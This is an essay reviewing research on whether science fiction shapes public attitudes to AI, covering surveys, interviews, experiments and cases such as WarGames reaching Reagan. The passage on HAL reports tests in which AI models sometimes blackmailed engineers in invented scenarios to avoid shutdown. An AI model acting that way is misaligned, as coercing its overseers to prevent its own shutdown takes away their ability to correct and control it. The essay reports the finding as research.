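*Scary Robots* reports a survey from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few people had talked to a capable AI system. The sample was 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing things such as learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, although they were only asked what AI was.

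The respondents then rated eight scenarios, one for each of the four hopes and four fears. In the table, people count as concerned about a scenario, excited about it or expecting it if they chose one of the three most extreme points on a ten-point scale.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
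| Ease (hope) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Two of the supposed hopes worried more people than they excited. One was the perfect artificial friend, which Cave and colleagues had worded to sound entirely pleasant. They infer that people saw the drawback anyway. The figures for obsolescence are less clear because its description mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation.

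Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI, and every specific title they gave was a film or television series. Fourteen responses are too few to support a conclusion in either direction. Respondents were asked what AI was, so someone whose idea of it came from a film had no particular reason to mention the film.

For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019. They asked people where they had learned about AI and allowed several answers. Social media came first with 45%, followed by television reports with 42% and films or television shows with 40%. Only 13% named their own use of AI products, a figure that must have risen a great deal since.

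People reported learning about AI from entertainment about as often as from television news, but they did not report what they had learned from it. One American respondent wondered whether anyone watched films, since in science fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly". Others have probably seen the same films without becoming worried.

Feelings about AI varied widely between countries. When asked what emotions AI brought to mind, between 30% and 33% of people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France gave worried answers, compared with 21% in Brazil, 14% in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. South Korea's low figure is weak support for the idea that East Asia is more relaxed about AI, because 61% of South Koreans expected AI to weaken personal relationships, the highest share in any country surveyed. Kelley and colleagues link the South Korean answers to everyday contact with robots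 and automated homes, but they did not survey Japan. Their online panels also overrepresented city dwellers in the poorer countries, and Indian respondents are known for giving answers they think will please.

Films show machines seizing control, and 45% of Britons were concerned about computers becoming more powerful than people, but this match between the studies of fiction and the surveys does not show that the films caused the concern. Film-makers choose subjects that already frighten their audiences, and both the films and the concern may be responses to something else, such as news about automation. Samuel Butler had the same worry before there were any films.

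The details of the British survey also fit poorly with the idea that people simply get their picture of AI from films. The scenarios people knew best concerned work and convenience, which they could have picked up from the news or from a household gadget. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely than others to have heard of an AI uprising (39% against 47%), although British tabloids often illustrate AI news with a picture of the Terminator.

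### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter asked instead whether science fiction limits the futures people can imagine, even if they don't believe what they see on screen. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest aged 19 to 23, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected.

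Students easily came up with bad futures, such as uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third at some point just named a film and relied on the interviewer to know it. One student's complete answer was "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes. Most were improved versions of the present, and very few students could name a film that showed a better future. One of the few films they did mention was *Her*, which suggests that audiences don't agree on which stories are gloomy.

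Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction before anyone asked about it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Few students took the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and most thought it exaggerated real problems. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the pessimism and become more favourable to AI. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that people may also dismiss real dangers because they sound like film plots, though the interviews did not test this.

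Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the students' vivid bad futures and thin good ones an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of hopeful stories. They want more ambitious utopias, whereas the scholars interviewed in 2020 wanted more realism. The student interviews are good evidence that the gap existed in this group, but weaker evidence about its cause. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever people have watched. The students themselves said that happy people make poor drama. The study had no comparison group that had grown up without such films, and 60 students in one city can't represent the public.

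In the first round of interviews, in 2021 and 2022, many students had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri and got most of their ideas about AI from films. By the second round, in 2024, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Using the tools may not explain the change, because the second group were different people who had also lived through two years of news about AI. Some in the second group thought the fluency of chatbots made the fears in films more credible, while others thought using one showed how much films exaggerate.

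## Do stories about AI change opinions about AI?

The students in Budapest knew the plots of many AI films, but someone who knows the plot of *The Terminator* can hold any opinion about AI. Most researchers who have looked for an effect on opinion have compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. A few have run randomised experiments, usually with a phrase, a picture or a short passage instead of a whole story. Most of the data come from the United States and predate ChatGPT.

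### A panel survey from 2020

In March 2020, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of those who did not watch the genre, according to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020). The result surprised Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, because films so often show AI as a threat.

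The gap did not appear in a stricter test. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 adults, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4 by averaging answers to three questions, about developing AI, public funding for AI research and banning AI altogether. They also asked how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news, and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues.

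Once they allowed for differences such as party, religion, education and income, they found no reliable link between science fiction viewing and support in March. Viewing did not predict how support changed by the autumn either. People who watched nearly every day ended up about 0.06 points higher than people who watched less than a few times a month, a difference well within chance. The estimate is fairly precise. Judging by its standard error, the true difference probably lies between a tenth of a point less support and a quarter of a point more.

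An average close to zero can hide effects in opposite directions, and Brewer and colleagues found signs of this. The link between viewing and support was more positive among people who followed technology news and more negative among people who often talked about technology.

Their published coefficients give a predicted difference in autumn support of 3 × (0.02 + 0.06N − 0.09T) between daily and rare viewers of science fiction who started from the same level in March. N is a person's attention to technology news and T is how often they talk about technology, each scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day).

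| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | Daily viewers compared with rare viewers (points on a 0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.06 |
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.60 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.75 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.21 |
| Average | Average | +0.04 |

The two large figures apply to people who follow technology news every day but hardly ever talk about technology, or who talk about it every day but ignore the news. Few Americans are likely to do either. For an average respondent, the two habits nearly cancel out. Adding all the combinations of habits to the analysis explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support, and Brewer and colleagues warn readers not to overstate the importance of these combinations.

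The researchers suggest that news coverage influenced how viewers interpreted the films. In 114 stories about AI from major American outlets during the survey period, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger let loose. Such coverage may have made friendly robots seem plausible and murderous ones exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect, because a murderous computer is more fun to talk about than a helpful one. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers did not record what anyone read, watched or said. If the explanation about news coverage is right, the same film could reassure viewers in a year of hopeful headlines and frighten them in a year of alarming ones.

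The panel has other limits. It ran through the first months of the pandemic, when some reporters described AI as a weapon against the virus, so 2020 may not be typical. Its measure of fiction was as crude as the one in the genome-editing survey, since a single question covered everything from *Star Trek*, whose android Data is a hero, to *The Terminator*. *Great Expectations?*, a survey about robots, used a finer measure, asking people which of 16 robot films or series they had seen, how well they remembered them, and whether they saw the main robots as good or bad.

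Brewer and colleagues also asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% named something from science fiction, 13% mentioned a danger such as a takeover, surveillance or lost jobs, and 9% mentioned a benefit. Fiction came up much more often than in the British survey, which had asked people to say what AI was. Those who named a fictional AI were no more opposed to real AI than those who didn't. Many people may simply associate the word "Terminator" with AI, whatever their opinion of the technology.

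### Beliefs about fictional and real AI

Fiction could also shape what people believe AI can do without making them more or less favourable to it. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin investigated this using focus groups and a nationwide online survey with 1,222 responses. Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021) released the survey data in a file dated 10 April 2020, so these answers also predate ChatGPT.

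People's beliefs about AI in entertainment were associated with their beliefs about real AI. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, reports that 11% of respondents referred to a fictional AI, such as HAL 9000 or the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2, when describing AI in one word, the same share as in the Delaware survey. Respondents thought most films and games portrayed AI both positively and negatively, and they judged *Black Mirror* the most realistic, at 56.9%.

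The association between people's beliefs about film robots and their beliefs about real AI doesn't show that people learn about AI from films. Their beliefs about real AI can also shape how they interpret films, because viewers use what they know about the world to make sense of a story. Someone who is sure that real machines have no feelings may decide that a film robot is only imitating feelings. People who generally credit machines with a lot, or with little, would also give matching answers about film robots and real AI.

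Nader and colleagues called public knowledge of AI "patchy". One mistaken idea in their data, according to Pintér, was that AI could replace human labour but could not feel emotion. The first half of that belief hardly looks mistaken in 2026. To find out whether fiction misinforms people about AI, researchers need a list of correct answers, and that list can go out of date within a few years.

### Technologies that nobody has built

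In February 2024, after ChatGPT's release, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies much further off than chatbots: mind uploading, which would copy a person's consciousness into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. They used quotas for age, gender, race, education, income and region so that the sample resembled the population.

After adjustment for background and news habits, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.9 points higher than rare viewers on a 0–4 scale of support for mind uploading, and about 0.5 points higher for terraforming. They also thought terraforming somewhat more likely to happen, but there was no reliable difference in how likely the two groups thought mind uploading was.

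Fiction rarely makes mind uploading look appealing. One episode of *Black Mirror* shows uploaded minds imprisoned as virtual servants, and another shows one being repeatedly electrocuted. The researchers suggest that even a frightening film can show people that a technology could exist and do something remarkable. They cite as a precedent *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that created enthusiasm for virtual reality. If they are right, anticipatory fiction meant to slow AI down may also make some people want it.

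As with any one-time survey, though, people's opinions may shape what they watch, rather than the reverse. The researchers find it implausible that many people care enough about terraforming to choose their viewing by it. They are probably right, but a general fondness for rockets and computers would be enough to explain both the viewing and the support. How immersed people felt in science fiction accounted for much of the link with support for terraforming but almost none of the link with support for mind uploading, so the immersion results don't establish which way the influence runs.

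### More afraid and more in favour

An earlier survey seems to contradict the Delaware figures. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans and found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The association was moderate and remained after they allowed for demographic differences. About 26% reported moderate or high fear.

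The two results are compatible because a viewer can find AI frightening and still want the government to pay for research on it, perhaps because it frightens them. Similarly, in the survey on genome editing, people who paid more attention to science fiction rated both the benefits and the risks as more likely. Science fiction may make people take a technology's benefits and risks more seriously, or people who take technology seriously may watch more science fiction. Whether fiction appears to turn people against AI or in favor of it will therefore depend on whether a survey measures only fear or only support.

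Age differences are also a poor guide to the effects of fiction, because generations differ in many things besides what they watch. In an Italian survey by Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca, people born between 1997 and 2003 were much more afraid of AI than older people, and the researchers partly blamed series and films such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. But in the American survey of 2024, younger people were keener than older people on uploading minds and transforming planets.

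### Why the answer on killer robots was "yes and no"

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether films influence public opinion about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Both sides of the debate over these weapons assume that they do. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots" to get attention, and supporters of the weapons reply that the phrase exploits a fear people got from films.

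In 2013, Young and Carpenter had the polling firm YouGov survey a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They tested whether people became more hostile to the weapons when the question called them "killer robots". They also gave people a list of popular films and series and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions on weapons, so they had science fiction fresh in their minds when they gave their opinions. The other half answered it afterwards.

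The two researchers explain on Good Authority that neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if they had gone through the list first. This held only for the most devoted fans. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of *Star Trek*, although the evidence on this point only partly supported the researchers' expectations.

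Carpenter reports on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the campaign's name made no difference either, since people supported a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" about as much as a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She thinks the campaigners were expressing a fear that people already had. This fits the reasons people gave in their own words, which were mostly philosophical, moral or tactical and rarely mentioned science fiction.

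The evidence for the "no" is stronger than the evidence for the "yes", because the researchers could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen. The fans' stronger reaction to the reminder is more persuasive, because the researchers assigned the reminder at random. It suggests that the films had left impressions that the reminder brought back, at least in this small group.

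Nobody in Young and Carpenter's experiment watched a film, so it can't support their further suggestion that films about killer robots have no measurable effect on most people. If nearly every American had already absorbed the idea of the murderous robot by 2013, a reminder of it would change little, however much the films had influenced opinion in earlier decades. The null result for a reminder is still good news for campaigners accused of scaremongering.

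### Pictures, short scenarios and clips

Pictures from films had a clearer effect than the phrase "killer robots". In an experiment within the 2020 Delaware survey, James Bingaman and colleagues had people read a text that presented AI as either social progress or an uncontrolled danger. The accompanying images showed friendly robots or menacing figures such as Skynet or Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with friendly robots and lowest among those who got the alarming text with menacing figures.

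Pintér concludes from this that science fiction films may fundamentally influence whether the public accepts AI. The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion, because people saw still images beside a text that told them what to think and did not follow a plot or get to know a character. It is better evidence about news stories on AI illustrated with a picture of the Terminator than about the film itself. Text alone can also have very little effect. In Obozintsev's experiment on news about AI, the way an article presented the technology had some effect on positive emotions but no discernible effect on opinions.

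Short written scenarios are closer to fiction. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two online experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on whether people hold one assistant's behaviour against its whole group. Participants read about a workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human. They then gave their views of such assistants in the first experiment, and of AIs and humans in general in the second. The researchers concluded that humans "judge all AIs for the actions of one".

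If a few lines about a badly behaved chatbot can lower people's opinion of other AIs, a two-hour film about HAL might do more. But film audiences know that HAL is fictional and runs a spaceship, while the chatbot in the scenario did an ordinary office job, so people may more readily group the chatbot with real AI. That would give present-focused fiction an advantage in changing opinions about AI, though the experiments did not compare the two kinds of story.

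Ardra P. Kumar and S. Rukmini surveyed 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Of these students, 77.3% thought that mechanisation would transform the world by 2030, and nearly half considered a takeover by machines realistic. Kumar and Rukmini argue that such films actively shape anxiety about technology. But as Pintér points out, they do not report what the students thought beforehand. The study therefore cannot show whether the films changed the students' opinions, and engineering students may already have had strong views about machines.

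Another experiment used a 12-minute segment of the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", in which a digital copy of a person's mind has to serve as a household assistant. The researchers split the segment according to the copy's situation and randomly assigned people to one of three versions. They asked viewers how sympathetic they felt towards the copy, how concerned they were about its welfare, and how likely they thought it was that such an AI would ever exist. The experiment shows that randomised studies using professional fiction are feasible. But because everyone watched some version of the same story, it can only compare scenes and can't show how watching differs from not watching.

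### How typical these studies are

A writer could easily cite only Liang and Lee to blame Hollywood, or only the Delaware panel to acquit it. A review by Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest interviews, provides a check on such selective citation. It covers English-language research on AI, robots and science fiction published up to 2025. Its section on the general public includes about ten projects, among them the surveys by Brewer, Nader, Cave, and Liang and Lee, and the experiments on killer robots and pictures.

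He concludes that science fiction gives people shared references for thinking about AI, and that its influence on them is complex, dependent on context and not "linear". Watching gloomy films, in other words, does not simply make people gloomy. The Delaware panel is his clearest example. He also notes that theorists who write about fiction and the public tend to describe a simple, harmful influence, while researchers who ask people tend to find a more complicated one.

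In 2008 Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger published an analysis of 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but frequently as a joke or with irony, and as shorthand for views they already held. They rarely treated it as a source of facts. Counting these references would therefore overstate how much fiction had persuaded them.

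Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, which lets them blame films for the public's worries about a technology instead of addressing those worries. This is a fair warning for people who study AI too, because someone who mentions "Skynet" may have a serious point about who controls a military system.

Pintér's conclusion is reasonable, but "complex" could mean either that fiction has strong effects on various groups that cancel out, or that its effects are weak and the differences between studies are mostly noise. He does not average the results, and doing so would be hard because the studies measured different things, including fear, support and word associations. In the Delaware panel, the mixed effects explained only a small share of the variation, which points towards weak effects, at least over six months. Pintér also found very few experiments and a lack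 of long-term studies.

### Fiction compared with news and with using AI

Some of these researchers measured other influences alongside fiction. The table shows the difference between people who watched science fiction or followed the news most and those who did so least. The March 2020 row instead compares frequent viewers with non-viewers, and users of voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa with non-users. All figures except those for March 2020 are adjusted for other differences between the groups.

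| What researchers measured | Science fiction | Science or technology news | Using AI oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in favour of developing AI, March 2020 | +12 percentage points | not reported | +12 percentage points |
| Support for AI in autumn 2020, allowing for support in March (0–4) | +0.06 | +0.30 | not measured |
| Support for mind uploading, February 2024 (0–4) | +0.93 | +1.26 | not measured |
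| Support for terraforming, February 2024 (0–4) | +0.48 | +1.23 | not measured |

News was more strongly linked than fiction to opinions about AI wherever researchers measured both. In the 2020 panel, only news was reliably linked to a change in opinion. But the margins of error overlap, and news was not a strong influence either. People who followed it nearly every day differed by less than a third of a point from people who hardly followed it. People choose their news as well as their films, so some of the keenest readers might have become more positive about AI anyway.

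The surveys offer little evidence about the effects of using AI. The 12-point gap for voice assistants may mean that talking to Alexa reassures people, as Brewer suggested at the time, or that people who distrust AI don't buy voice assistants. The panel's closest measure of AI use was how much people relied on technology in daily life. Those who relied on it more were more supportive of AI in March, but their support did not grow faster than other people's afterwards.

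An experiment by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), reported in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, gives better evidence. In April 2023, when many people had still never used a chatbot, they recruited 220 people and had some of them hold a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot, more inclined to enjoy it, and more critical of what it could do. It also made them less afraid of AI in some familiar areas, such as medicine, but it did not change their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas or their hopes for what AI might do for society.

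One short conversation with a weak model is a poor substitute for years of daily use, and with 220 people the researchers could easily have missed effects as small as those that stories usually have. If the result holds, however, people do not apply what they learn from a chatbot to future machines. Their ideas about superhuman AI must come from elsewhere, and fiction, news reports and the public statements of AI companies are obvious candidates.

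### The experiment nobody has run

These studies don't support the idea that science fiction has turned the public against AI. Frequent viewers were, if anything, more favourable to developing it, and opinions in the Delaware panel didn't change overall. Fiction seems to affect its devoted fans more, but the effect varies with the question. Fans were more afraid of robots in one survey, more opposed to autonomous weapons in another and keener on mind uploading in a third. All three differences could exist because people who already held these views were more likely to become fans.

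No study described here randomly assigned people to a complete story about AI or an unrelated one, measured their opinions of AI before and after, and followed up months later. Researchers have done most of this with climate fiction and with factual articles about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, surveyed people before and after they read packets of articles, one of which stressed severe risks to society.

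To inform the debate over anticipatory and present-focused fiction, the experiment would need at least four groups. The first would watch or read a story about superhuman AI, the second a story about a system people already use, such as the household assistant and the swindler, and the third a story unrelated to AI. The fourth would read a plain article giving the facts behind one of the AI stories. The researchers would have to ask separately about fear, support for development, present harms, existential risk and regulation, because a single question about attitudes to AI would hide the differences between them. They should also record how much each person already uses AI.

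The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 for dramas in laboratory experiments, which would take about 150 people per group to detect. Their estimate for ordinary viewing conditions, 0.11, would take about 1,300 per group, or 5,200 across the four groups. The experiment would need to start with more if some people can't be reached for the follow-up. The difference between the two AI stories is likely to be smaller than the effect of either, so detecting it would take even more people.

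Even this experiment would test only a single exposure, not a lifetime of such films. Its result would also depend heavily on which stories the researchers chose. A good thriller about a rogue superintelligence would have more effect than a dull story about a credit model simply because it was the better story, so the researchers would need several stories of each kind before they could say that one approach works better than the other.

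## Should science fiction stay ahead of the technology?

Nobody has yet shown by experiment that a story about superhuman AI changes what its audience thinks of real AI. But the case for anticipatory fiction depends only partly on its effect on average opinion. It also depends on timing and on whether a story reaches the few people who can act on it.

### The case for going first

Governments usually deal with a technology after it has spread. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that President Joe Biden thought Washington had acted too late on social media, and that young Americans now had mental health problems as a result. By the time most people recognised the harm, social media companies had built their businesses around holding users' attention.

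In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge explained why governments find it hard to act early. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, change is slow and expensive because so much else depends on it. Anticipatory fiction is supposed to supply some of the missing knowledge. A novelist can imagine a jealous husband or a bankrupt company using a machine long before engineers can build it, and readers can argue about the consequences while engineers can still change the design.

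Stories also give the public words and images to argue with. For example, people can object to a surveillance law just by saying "Big Brother". Doctorow tells Nautilus that the best science fiction gets people to argue about whom a gadget serves and whom it harms, and he says cyberpunk, the 1980s wave of novels about hackers and corporations, did this well. A shared phrase may not change anyone's mind, though. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, people thought no worse of autonomous weapons when the question used the phrase "killer robots". Such phrases may be more useful to people who are already worried and need to explain why.

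Brin uses the term "self-preventing prophecy" for a story that describes a disaster so convincingly that people act and prevent it. In an interview with Gizmodo, he calls this the highest form of science fiction and gives George Orwell as an example.

Brin thinks a useful warning identifies a failure that people could correct. He mentions *Gattaca*, about the social effects of instant genetic testing, and *Enemy of the State*, about unequal access to surveillance. He doesn't think most gloomy stories qualify. He complains that Michael Crichton's thrillers, such as *Jurassic Park*, blame scientists for overreaching, when each disaster happens because somebody did the work in secret and no critic could point out the flaw. He thinks stories do more harm than good when they teach that all one's neighbours are sheep and no institution deserves trust, which leaves the audience with nobody to turn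 to for a remedy.

It is hard to test whether a prophecy has prevented itself, because its author can take credit if the disaster doesn't happen and say that nobody listened if it does. Brin's main example is weak. He says that science fiction helped to bring about a moratorium on genetic engineering in the 1980s and the safety rules that biologists agreed at Asilomar in California. But biologists called for the moratorium in 1974 and met at Asilomar in February 1975, and the scientists who began the process were worried about their own experiments with a tumour virus. Fiction may have made the public more alert to escaped microbes, but the obvious candidate is Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain* (1969).

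The novelist Neal Stephenson wants writers to stay ahead for a different reason. In his essay "Innovation Starvation" (2011), he worried that the United States could no longer carry out big projects, and he asked science fiction for more ambitious futures. He argued that a good story gives a complete and plausible picture of a world in which some invention already exists. Engineers in a large organisation who have all read it don't need to keep explaining to each other what they are trying to build. He called these pictures hieroglyphs, citing Isaac Asimov's robots and Robert Heinlein's rocket ships. Arizona State University took up the idea, and an anthology of hopeful stories called *Hieroglyph* appeared in 2014.

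Both writers rely on readers to recognize whether a story describes a future to prevent, as Brin's kind does, or one to bring about, as Stephenson's does.

### What four stories got right and wrong

In E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, talk to each other through glowing plates and give lectures to audiences they never meet. In an interview with Kane, *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, the historian counts it among the "terrifyingly prescient" works of science fiction. Forster anticipated video calls and people who dislike meeting in person, and he described a system that no single person fully understands. But his Machine belongs to nobody, makes no profit and can't hold a conversation. It fails by wearing out, whereas people who worry about AI today mostly fear systems that keep running.

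Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) is closer to today's technology. Every home has a "logic", a screen and keyboard connected to a shared store of data. A manufacturing fault makes one of them, Joe, eager to be as useful as possible. Joe means no harm, but soon the whole network will tell anyone how to rob a bank or get away with murder. The technicians can't shut the network down because every business depends on it. Leinster foresaw home computers, online information and a helpful machine that gives dangerous advice. But Joe's answers are all correct, while today's chatbots often make things up. A repairman also ends the crisis by unplugging Joe, which wouldn't work with a chatbot today because none depends on a single home machine.

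In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL chats naturally with the crew, recognises faces and reads lips, all of which computers can now do. The film dated these abilities about thirty years too early, since HAL says it went into service in 1992. HAL also boasts that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake, but language models do make mistakes.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL turns on the crew when it learns that they may disconnect it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests at the AI company Anthropic in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid a shutdown. HAL's behaviour now looks like the film's best prediction, but the film may have helped to cause what it appears to predict, because such models learn from writing that includes stories with plots like HAL's.

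SL Huang's "Murder by Pixel" appeared in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. It is written as a magazine investigation into who is responsible for a chatbot that hounds a man to death with abusive messages. Huang was right that people would link chatbots to deaths and struggle to assign blame, and grieving families have since sued chatbot companies. But in the story an individual programmer makes the chatbot and it seeks out its victim, while the lawsuits concern commercial products that people chose to use, often for companionship.

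Huang's story is the most accurate of the four and gave the least warning. Forster's readers had a century to prepare but could hardly have known what to prepare for. Four stories are too few to establish a pattern, but a trade-off between accuracy and warning time is plausible. A writer who stays close to existing technology has less to guess but leaves readers less time to act on the warning.

The successes of these stories alone don't show that science fiction predicts well, because some stories would get several claims right by luck. Suppose that 1,000 stories each make ten claims about future machines, and that each claim has a 5% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that a given story gets at least three right is 1 − (0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸), or about 1.2%. About a dozen of the 1,000 authors would therefore seem to have foreseen the future by luck alone,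 and theirs are the stories that editors reprint and readers remember.

Readers also decide what counts as a success after they know what happened. They count Forster's glowing plate as a prediction of the video call and ignore his fleet of airships. A fair test would require listing a story's claims before looking at the results, counting the failures as well as the successes, and comparing the author with other people who made forecasts at the time.

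A bad predictive record weakens Brin's argument less, because a warning that people heed won't come true. But Brin's defenders can't count accurate stories as evidence of foresight and inaccurate ones as evidence of disasters averted. They need evidence that a story changed what somebody did.

### Two films that reached a president

The best-documented example is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct the film's effect on the American government.

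President Ronald Reagan watched WarGames at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. A week later Vessey reported that the problem was "much worse than you think." Fifteen months of memos and studies led to a classified directive, NSDD-145, which put the National Security Agency in charge of securing the country's computers, including private ones.

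Kaplan's account is good evidence that Reagan's question started the review, but weaker evidence that the United States would otherwise have had no such policy. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers, and a small group of scientists and spies had worried about it ever since. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and was the directive's main author, knew that the NSA was already hacking Soviet and Chinese communications. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with recent advances in microelectronics. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee made the news by breaking into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. The government would probably have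 acted eventually, but the film seems to have brought the problem to the president's attention sooner.

Members of Congress also saw clips from the film during hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. Other retellings add little independent support. The Modern War Institute at West Point, for example, summarises a talk by Kaplan himself.

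*WarGames* was hardly ahead of the technology. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had heard from a hacker about software that dialled every number in an area code to find other computers. They asked Ware whether anyone could really reach NORAD that way. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a connection open. Officials acted on the film's break-in by phone, which was already possible in 1983, but the directive did not deal with its more futuristic danger, a military computer that can't tell a simulated war from a real one.

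Congress later overrode part of the policy by passing a law from Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas who objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers. A film can bring a problem to a president's attention, but it has no influence over whether the solution is good.

Reagan was also an unusually receptive viewer. He had grown up on Edgar Rice Burroughs's stories about Mars, and according to New America, he often said that the Americans and Soviets would unite if aliens invaded, and even told Mikhail Gorbachev so. *The good guys win*, a dissertation about Reagan's use of fiction, argues that novels and westerns gave him "synthetic experiences" that helped him imagine the near future. Daniel and Musgrave apply the same idea to audiences in general, but a president this receptive to fiction is a poor guide to how other officials respond to it. Sarantakes, in *The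 Future-War Literature of the Reagan Era*, concludes that many Americans read novels about a third world war, but only a few of the novelists influenced national security.

The evidence for *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is much thinner. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Biden watched it at Camp David in the months before 30 October 2023, when he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told Boak and O'Brien that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about.

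Reed's remark implies that Biden was already concerned. Biden had discussed AI with campaigners in San Francisco in June, before the film reached cinemas. His Cabinet and his science advisers each held two meetings on AI. He had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien connect his interest in labelling AI-generated material to these fakes, and they don't trace any part of the order to the film. Reed's story would be true even if the film hadn't changed a word of the order. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

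### Writers who doubt it can be done

Ursula K. Le Guin wrote in a 1976 introduction to her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive." She thought that writers who simply extend a trend nearly always end up predicting something between the loss of human liberty and the end of life on Earth. Jemisin similarly told Nautilus that science fiction writers examine whatever they are working through in the present, as other fiction writers do, but more allegorically.

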